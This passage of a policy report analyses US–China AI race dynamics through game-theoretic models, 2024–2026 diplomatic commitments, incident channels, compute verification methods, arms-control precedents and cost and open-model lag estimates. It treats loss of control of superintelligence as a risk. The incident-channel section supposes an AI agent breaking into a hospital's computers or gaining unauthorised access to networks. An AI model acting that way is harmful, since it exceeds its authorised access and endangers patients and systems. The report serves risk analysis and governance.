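Luck also changes how knowledge of capabilities affects safety. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are nearly equal cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and his colleagues find that a race is safer on average when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. Their historical example is the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

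In the RAND collection to which James Fearon contributed, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself makes companies and countries careless. Under the 2023 model, Kreps's case for transparency is good if AI gives a modest advantage but poor if a small lead decides everything. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year. If he is right, transparency would probably show the two countries that they are close.

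These models deal with knowledge of what a rival can do. Inspectors who check whether a state is keeping a promise provide knowledge of what it is doing, which is mainly what the other parties to an agreement need. Governments might therefore want an agreement under which inspections reveal broken promises but as little as possible about who is ahead.

### When a state gains by holding back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced the choice to one inequality. Two equal countries each pick a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

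(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt when c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, it gains 2, so careful development is stable only if the shared danger costs more than 2.

In this model, no danger is large enough to make a country hold back once its rival has accelerated, because the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If China has already accelerated, the United States adds nothing to that cost by joining in. In the invented example, by contrast, the United States can halve the risk by staying out. The RAND assumption is closer to the truth if one reckless project is enough to bring about a disaster, while the invented example is closer if each project is a separate gamble. Abraham and her colleagues acknowledge that changing their assumption would change the strategies.

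They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round has a probability p of passing without AGI, and the countries meanwhile earn money from ordinary AI. Careful development is stable for countries that settle on one pace if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is what a country earns per round when both are careful and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. In the example above, let c be 1, so that a one-time choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. If p is 90 percent, careful development survives as long as it earns at least 0.11 more per round than racing. If p falls to 50 percent, it must earn 1 more. As AGI gets closer, ordinary profits matter less and the final prize matters more.

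If countries can also respond to their rival's past actions, each can threaten to accelerate forever after a single betrayal. This threat works when AGI is far off and both countries gain more from mutual caution than from mutual racing. Like other threats to retaliate, it loses its force once one side has a decisive advantage, so a government that wants to rely on repeated interaction has reason to start early.

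Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow loss of control to be far worse than losing the race. They measure its cost, C, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and σ stands for technological uncertainty. A state that pauses takes full precautions, with a safety level of 1. One that races has a level s of 0.85, which means a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. For two equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

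C ≥ (W / (2(1 − s))) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) − 1

and the best reply to a rival that races when

C ≥ (sW / (2(1 − s))) × (exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1) − 1

These conditions produce the following boundaries:

| Two equal states | Race whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
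| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

The stag hunt arises in a much wider range of cases here than in the invented example. In the first row, two states that think loss of control is five times as bad as winning is good would both pause if they trusted each other and both race if they did not. More uncertainty about the technology, or a smaller advantage for the winner, makes pausing attractive even to states that think loss of control would be less bad.

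A lead gives the two states different incentives. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the leader should pause once C passes about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The state behind should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a rare chance to catch up. Roussel and his colleagues call this situation "subversion", and it closely matches the American fear that China would use a slowdown to overtake the United States.

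The paper calls its pause a moratorium, but in its equations one state still wins after both have paused. It shows that a slower and perfectly safe race is rational. A lasting ban, under which neither country gets superintelligence, would need a separate argument. The 15 percent risk is also a rough choice, based on surveys that include one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of extremely bad outcomes.

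Roussel and his colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, citing open letters from 2023, Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety and the new national safety institutes. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's change of mind are better evidence that alarm is growing, at least inside AI companies. But almost all of this evidence comes from the West, and the model requires Beijing to be worried too.

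### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises behind the case for racing to superintelligence also make a race extremely dangerous. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. Without these premises, they argue, the United States would have no reason to race.

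If an American project would end China's nuclear deterrent, China has good reason to attack it before completion. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to escape this danger, and think that each one fails:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States might hide the project. But a project of that size needs enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, all of which China could watch.
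- China might hold off because it thinks it can win. But then the race is so close that the United States has no spare lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. The United States gains no lasting lead if China can steal the research, but China has more reason to use force if it can't.

If the premises are true, loss of control is also more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would probably be decisive only if it improved too fast for other states to catch up or intervene, and at that speed researchers would struggle to develop new methods of control in time. The third danger is domestic, since whoever controlled such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China.

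They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and its rival 0, although their printed table reverses these two numbers. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same, so they believe an agreement could survive very imperfect verification.

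That conclusion depends heavily on giving the restrained loser a payoff of 0. Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case for a state. If the restrained loser gets −100 instead, and the other payoffs stay the same, the required confidence rises from 11 to 93 percent. They could answer that a race might end in war or extinction, so mutual racing should have a very low payoff too. That would lower the required confidence again, by an amount that depends on how likely those disasters are.

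Their argument has a gap at the same point. They show convincingly that, on their premises, both states would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each state must also prefer restraint to racing alone while its rival holds back. The dangers they describe would threaten a lone racer too, though probably less, since it could take its time. They decline to estimate how likely loss of control is, although that probability can determine which game the states are in. In the invented example, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma when the disaster is ten times as large as the prize and r is 5 percent.

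Another example shows how trust could make restraint the safer choice. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control. Building is then safer for them, even though it puts humanity at risk. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, holding back would be safer, even if the leaders were just as self-interested as before.

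Advocates of American primacy can also reply that they need only a serious chance of a decisive advantage, and that Beijing may not be sure enough of that advantage to start a war. This weakens the trap, but also the case for a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman object to the attempt to reach superintelligence first, not to the United States keeping a general technological lead over China.

### What the models leave out

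The simplest models treat each country as a single player, but the American side includes several companies that compete fiercely. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, and Roussel and his colleagues expect that adding players to theirs would leave less room for a pause. The exception in Armstrong's model is a race in which capability matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. OpenAI and Anthropic know a good deal about each other's AI models, so the exception probably does not apply to them.

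Domestic politics can also change a leader's payoffs. Roussel and his colleagues point out that an American governing party has to win elections every few years, which may lead it to choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run. In the invented example, suppose a president expects to leave office before any disaster and so counts only half the harm it would do. He would then race regardless of what China does at any risk below 20 percent, up from 11 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, he would race even though it would be in the country's interest to hold back. Chinese leaders do not face elections, but they too may care more about their own careers and their party's survival than about the country's safety.

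The gap between leader and laggard also matters in several models besides the moratorium paper's. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Bitter hostility can lead a capable laggard to take the risk. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain for such cases, in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcement, but when the prize is large it works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. The United States could offer China medical or energy technology on these terms, although its export controls restrict China's access to technology.

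A model with a single choice between racing and holding back also leaves out timing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously. In one stable pattern, the leader races until it gets a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up, while the follower always races. Faster progress in safety makes this pattern more likely, but even safety research that moves almost as fast as AI does not rule out an all-out race. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

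Finally, Abraham and her colleagues assume that both countries judge the dangers alike, and Roussel and his colleagues assign both the same cost of losing control. But Trump's praise of AI suggests that he puts the risk (r) very low, while Xi's calls for human control suggest a higher figure. If both men mean what they say, China should expect the United States to race whatever China does. In the invented example, a Chinese government that put the risk at 12 percent would then race as well, while one that put it at 20 percent would hold back and hope that the Americans did not lose control of their AI. Inspections could reassure an American government that wanted to hold back, but they would do little to persuade one that saw no great danger in racing.

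## What the two governments have agreed and what can be verified

Since 2024 the United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of AI incidents. None of these promises is a treaty or limits what either country may build, and the two governments have so far agreed to nothing that would require inspections.

### Geneva and Lima

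Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed near San Francisco six months earlier. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the exchanges "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the meeting produced no joint statement. In separate accounts, the American side said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

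On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment, and it is the most precise one they have made on AI, but it requires little of them. It does not cover AI that detects incoming missiles, ranks targets or advises a president, so a leader who had ten minutes to act on a computer's warning would still comply with it.

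Then the talks lapsed. According to Fudan University, a second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026, though their governments described this differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol" of best practices, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between governments, but spoke more broadly of promoting AI's development and governance. Fudan University observes that Bessent's version shifts attention from the two countries' military rivalry to a threat both can condemn.

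Bessent also gave a power-based explanation for the talks, saying that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead" and that China wanted guardrails because of this lead. In response, the Fudan commentary cites Stanford University figures that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a public ranking of models. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the narrow gap makes agreement harder because China can still believe it will catch up.

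Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI again just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and Bessent called them "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The two governments announced the summit's results on 26 September. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

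The American account matched this in substance but used a different name for the talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use this wording in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The difference may be harmless, but it could cause a misunderstanding in a crisis. An American warning of a "super intelligence incident" might concern an ordinary AI customer-service agent, while a Chinese official could take it to mean a machine that nobody can control.

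The September terms commit the two governments to talk and to build a channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally and replied that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

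### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would share practices for testing advanced models and establish the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Trump then said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, although he had just told the APEC leaders that he opposed global regulations.

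Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The account named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

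These accounts do not contradict each other. Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials preferred not to write down, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a military commitment. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's report, it is weaker evidence of an agreement than the Lima text.

It is also unclear what the presidents would have agreed to. In the same interview, Bessent said that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved, which is much narrower than "any military decisions". The broader wording would forbid the guns on American and Chinese warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, while the narrower wording would let AI pick thousands of targets once a general had approved the campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained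 how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Since the summit

Officials planned to hold the November round of the dialogue on the 27th, within the existing trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, which counts Bessent's September talks with He as the first round. It is unclear whether the officials met that day. On November 24, Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is also unclear whether the incident channel works, since Bessent was still talking about establishing it shortly before Shenzhen.

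In early December, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected American executives' calls to slow AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. But they favoured working with the United States on safety, and one of them, Gong Ke, suggested compulsory incident reporting like that in civil aviation. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

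### How an incident channel would run

If an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers, the Chinese government could warn Washington only if the company noticed and told it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, therefore told VOA that both countries first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments.

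Neither country has rules that fit this purpose well. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but the reports go to a state office with no role in diplomacy. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but these rules mainly cover harm to the operator's own network, not harm its AI agents do elsewhere.

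The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because that attack did little economic damage. Chan's threshold would mean fewer embarrassing messages for both governments, but it would exclude puzzling break-ins that one side might mistake for espionage.

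The channel also needs people to answer it, and Triolo suggests technical staff, perhaps at the countries' existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar system in stages. They opened their hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and in 1987 created permanently staffed centres to exchange such messages.

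The American experience with China has been less reassuring. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would take their calls. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the two navies' regular safety talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The talks later resumed, and Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a session in November. Either government could cut off an AI channel in the same way, probably during a crisis, when both would need it most.

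Triolo thinks that whether the channel survives tense periods would depend on how well it protects secrets. A useful notice would give the time of the incident, the network addresses the agent was using and a way to block it, but would not need to describe how the company trained the agent. If the agent broke in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, though, the notice might reveal the flaw to a government that would like to use it.

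The recipient also has to believe the warning. A government that had deliberately attacked the hospital would call it an accident too. A warning is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes the means to stop the agent, because a real attacker who sent such a warning would be giving up its own operation.

### What either side could check

Each government can tell whether the other attends talks. It would be harder to tell whether the other had concealed an accident whose effects stayed within its borders. Neither can do much to verify the other's promises of human control, because a drone that waits for a human order may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second.

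Limits on developing AI are in some ways easier to check, because the largest projects need so much equipment. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examined ten methods. A government can use some of them without its rival's permission, such as studying satellite images, energy use and customs records. Others require the rival to admit inspectors or to accept changes to its chips. The main methods compare as follows:

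| Method | What it could show | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | In use | Cannot show what the chips are computing |
| Chip accounting | How many advanced chips each country has | National sales and licence records exist; a shared register is a proposal | Smuggling and unreported production |
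| Data centre inspections | Whether declared chips are present and how their owner uses them | Proposal | May reveal secrets; misses undeclared sites |
| Checks built into chips | Where a chip is and what work it has done | Location software exists; reliable records of work are a proposal | The owner may tamper with the chip, or suspect the maker of spying |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Some legal protection in the United States; no international scheme | Great personal risk, especially in China |

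Satellite monitoring is the most advanced verification method. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimates the power of large data centres partly by counting cooling units in satellite images. Intelligence agencies have better images. Epoch AI also uses building permits and company announcements, which help less when a government wants to hide a site.

Chip accounting should be feasible because only a few companies can make the best chips, but existing records are poor. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Given that uncertainty, a register of existing chips would begin with a serious gap. A register of new chips would be more accurate, but China would have to open its factories to inspection.

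*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to connect chips to the work they do. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code computed from the model's parameters. An inspector would later read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of a permitted training run that accounted for each one. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could gather a large number outside the system.

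The inspector would need to check only a few chips. In a hypothetical case where China had declared 2 million chips and used 300,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of those 300,000 more than 99 percent of the time. But if the 300,000 were missing from the register, even a much larger sample drawn from it would not include any of them.

Shavit's method also relies on the doubtful assumptions that the chip's owner cannot falsify the fingerprints and that the owner trusts the chip. Nvidia has developed software that can report a chip's location, but in July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned the company over possible back doors in its H20 chip. Fudan University reports that fear of tampering grew in January 2026, when American rules began to require chips sold to China to pass through the United States for testing. An agreement would probably need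 chips or monitoring devices that engineers from both countries had examined.

### The size of a hidden training run

Published figures give a rough idea of how hard it would be to hide a large project. For example, a Chinese developer might want to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days on Nvidia's H200, the best American chip that China may buy under licence. A run of that size would take about twice as many operations as Epoch AI estimates the American company xAI used for its Grok 4 model in 2025.

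An H200 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. Meta achieved roughly 40 percent of its chips' maximum speed when it trained its Llama 3.1 model, so the developer might get 396 trillion. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip would perform about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations. The number of chips needed is then

10²⁷ ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 293,000

Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. With another 20 percent for cooling and other equipment, an assumed figure, the project needs about 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Smaller or slower runs would be easier to hide:

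| Training run | H200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations in 100 days | 293,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations in a year | 80,000 | 120 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | 29,000 | 45 megawatts |

A satellite would almost certainly spot a new 450-megawatt site. A 45-megawatt site would be harder to distinguish from an ordinary data centre, and a developer might split a larger run among ten sites of that size. The chips would be hard to obtain secretly, but China might be able to buy them openly. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Four full orders would be enough for the largest run in the table, though Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips.

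Any fixed limit would also become easier to evade. Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If this continued for two years, a developer could match the 10²⁷ run with about 37,000 chips and 56 megawatts. An agreement would have to lower its threshold repeatedly, which would bring a growing number of ordinary businesses under inspection.

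### When monitoring endangers the monitored

Better monitoring can make an agreement less acceptable. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state will sign only if monitoring can show that its rival is complying without revealing so much about the state's own forces that the rival could exploit it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, no deal is possible, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

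They find evidence for this in great-power rivalry before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To look for hidden weapons, UN inspectors had to visit the sites of Iraq's security organisations, but what they learned could help the United States attack the Iraqi government. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those organisations. Saddam Hussein therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where he had no weapons left to hide.

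A complete register of American data centres would help China verify an American promise on AI, but it would also show China which sites to target if it wanted to sabotage American AI. Inspections of training runs could also reveal American methods. China would face the same risks if it disclosed the same information, and the Communist Party dislikes foreign inspection of any kind.

AI also makes the tradeoff worse. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy. Inspectors then need extensive access to verify compliance. AI meets both conditions, although an agreement covering only the largest training runs would not require inspecting most of the economy.

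The most promising way to verify an agreement is monitoring that reveals little beyond whether each side is complying. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers concealed their design. For AI, a sealed computer might repeat a small part of a training run, compare the result with the developer's declaration, and show the inspector only whether they matched, so the developer would keep its model and methods secret.

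Nobody has yet shown that a device for verifying AI agreements would withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat it. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, so that verification could still work if one failed. But many of the necessary devices don't exist or haven't been seriously tested. The nuclear record also suggests caution. American and Russian scientists began developing instruments in the 1990s that could confirm a warhead was real without revealing its design, but no treaty has yet used them.

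### Three precedents

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest precedent for an international monopoly on advanced AI. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous atomic work, inspected every country, and punished violators without being subject to a Security Council veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only after these controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out later, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Stalin would also have had to open a closed country to inspection while only the United States had the bomb, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

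An American offer to share superintelligence once China had stopped its own projects could fail for the same reason. But in 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons, while today both countries have advanced AI, so neither would have to begin from nothing. However, an authority that owned all the dangerous AI work would have to take over some of the world's most valuable companies, whereas in 1946 there was no civilian atomic industry to take over.

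The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how hard it can be to prove violations of a ban without inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. Much of the best evidence came from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the secret weapons programme, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. When diplomats tried to add inspections to the treaty in 2001, the United States rejected their draft, partly because it feared exposing its own biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

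The comparison makes the largest training runs seem harder to detect than they are, because a laboratory can grow anthrax in an ordinary building, while the run in the first row of the table needs half the power output of a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits finished models better, since a spy could carry one on a few storage drives and a small data centre could run it. Those enforcing a treaty might therefore detect a forbidden project during training, but they would have little hope of finding every copy of the resulting model.

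The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), also concluded in 1972, are the most encouraging of the three. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers and relied on satellites to count them, so neither had to admit inspectors. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and they set up a commission to discuss suspected violations. They agreed to all this while American soldiers were still fighting in Vietnam against an army that the Soviet Union supplied.

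SALT limited what satellites could count, but satellite images could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to a single missile, so their arsenals kept growing within the rules. An agreement that counted data centres would have a similar gap, since better software gets more out of every chip. Satellite images would also not show what a data centre was being used for, a problem SALT's negotiators did not face because a missile silo has only one use.

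## Whether costs and technology force AI into few hands

Counting data centres is a useful check only while the most dangerous AI needs very large ones, which few organisations can afford. Some people think economics guarantees this. They believe no law or treaty could spread advanced AI widely, so the United States and China can only compete over which of them will hold it.

Their argument is strong because each advantage increases the others. Each generation of the best models costs several times more than the last, so companies drop out. Those that remain buy most of the advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. Customers choose their better models and so finance the next generation, and researchers join them to work where the chips are. Eventually AI does much of the research, and the leader improves too fast for others to keep up. Nobody has to cheat or lobby for this to happen.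 If a court broke up the leading company, its largest piece or a foreign rival would soon take its place.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Chips and staff made up most of the cost of models such as GPT-4, while electricity accounted for only a few percent.

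AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a newcomer that could pay for a single training run would still struggle to find out what to train. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Rhodium Group cites a report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time. He said Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions because they lacked the compute to train larger models.

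Smaller companies can try to get more out of their compute. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, doubts that they will out-invent larger rivals, which can test more ideas and pay for the best researchers. Copying is more promising. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less compute. But a copier may need three months to train its own version while the leader moves on, and the leader can read its rivals' papers too. Ho thinks distillation, training on a rival model's answers, helps followers most. He guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it, but he calls his evidence limited.

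### How costs can rise and fall at once

Suppose a frontier training run costs $900 million today, the compute used in such runs grows fivefold a year, and the price of compute stays the same. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. The starting cost is invented, but the improvement in methods is close to what Ho and his colleagues found in 2024, a halving of the required compute every eight months.

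| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the best model | $900 million | $4.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Training a model as good as today's best | $900 million | $300 million | $100 million |

Over the same two years, the cost of staying at the frontier rises 25-fold, to more than most companies can pay (top row), while the cost of today's best capability falls to a ninth, within reach of a large university or a small country (bottom row). The table can therefore be cited for both the view that AI will concentrate in few hands and the view that it will spread.

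The example also shows how a company with far less money can stay close behind. More compute and better methods together improve the frontier 15-fold a year, measured in effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it). A company with the same methods and a tenth of the leader's compute is therefore behind by

ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. If copying makes its compute go three times as far, the lag falls to about five months. Either lag stays constant as long as the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year. A company that can never spend more than $100 million also starts about ten months behind, but after two years it is two years behind. A smaller budget is survivable, then, but a budget that stops growing is not. The inevitability argument needs followers to run out of money, and so far several have not.

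### How far behind open models are

Capability spreads mainly through open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its researchers combined scores from many benchmarks into one index and repeatedly resampled the scores to allow for measurement error. For each day, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better, meaning that the open model beat it in at least 5 percent of the samples.

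That is a generous standard, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher. The gap on the index was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading American companies also don't always release their best models, and outsiders can't test the unreleased ones.

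*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the first reason. It found that open models' lag was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact of how the private tests are run. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

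Other researchers have studied the lag in hacking, where it matters most for security. They include the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its report on frontier trends, and Epoch AI again, in a later finding listed in its *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate, counting the days an open model took to reach an earlier frontier score.

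| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
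| Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

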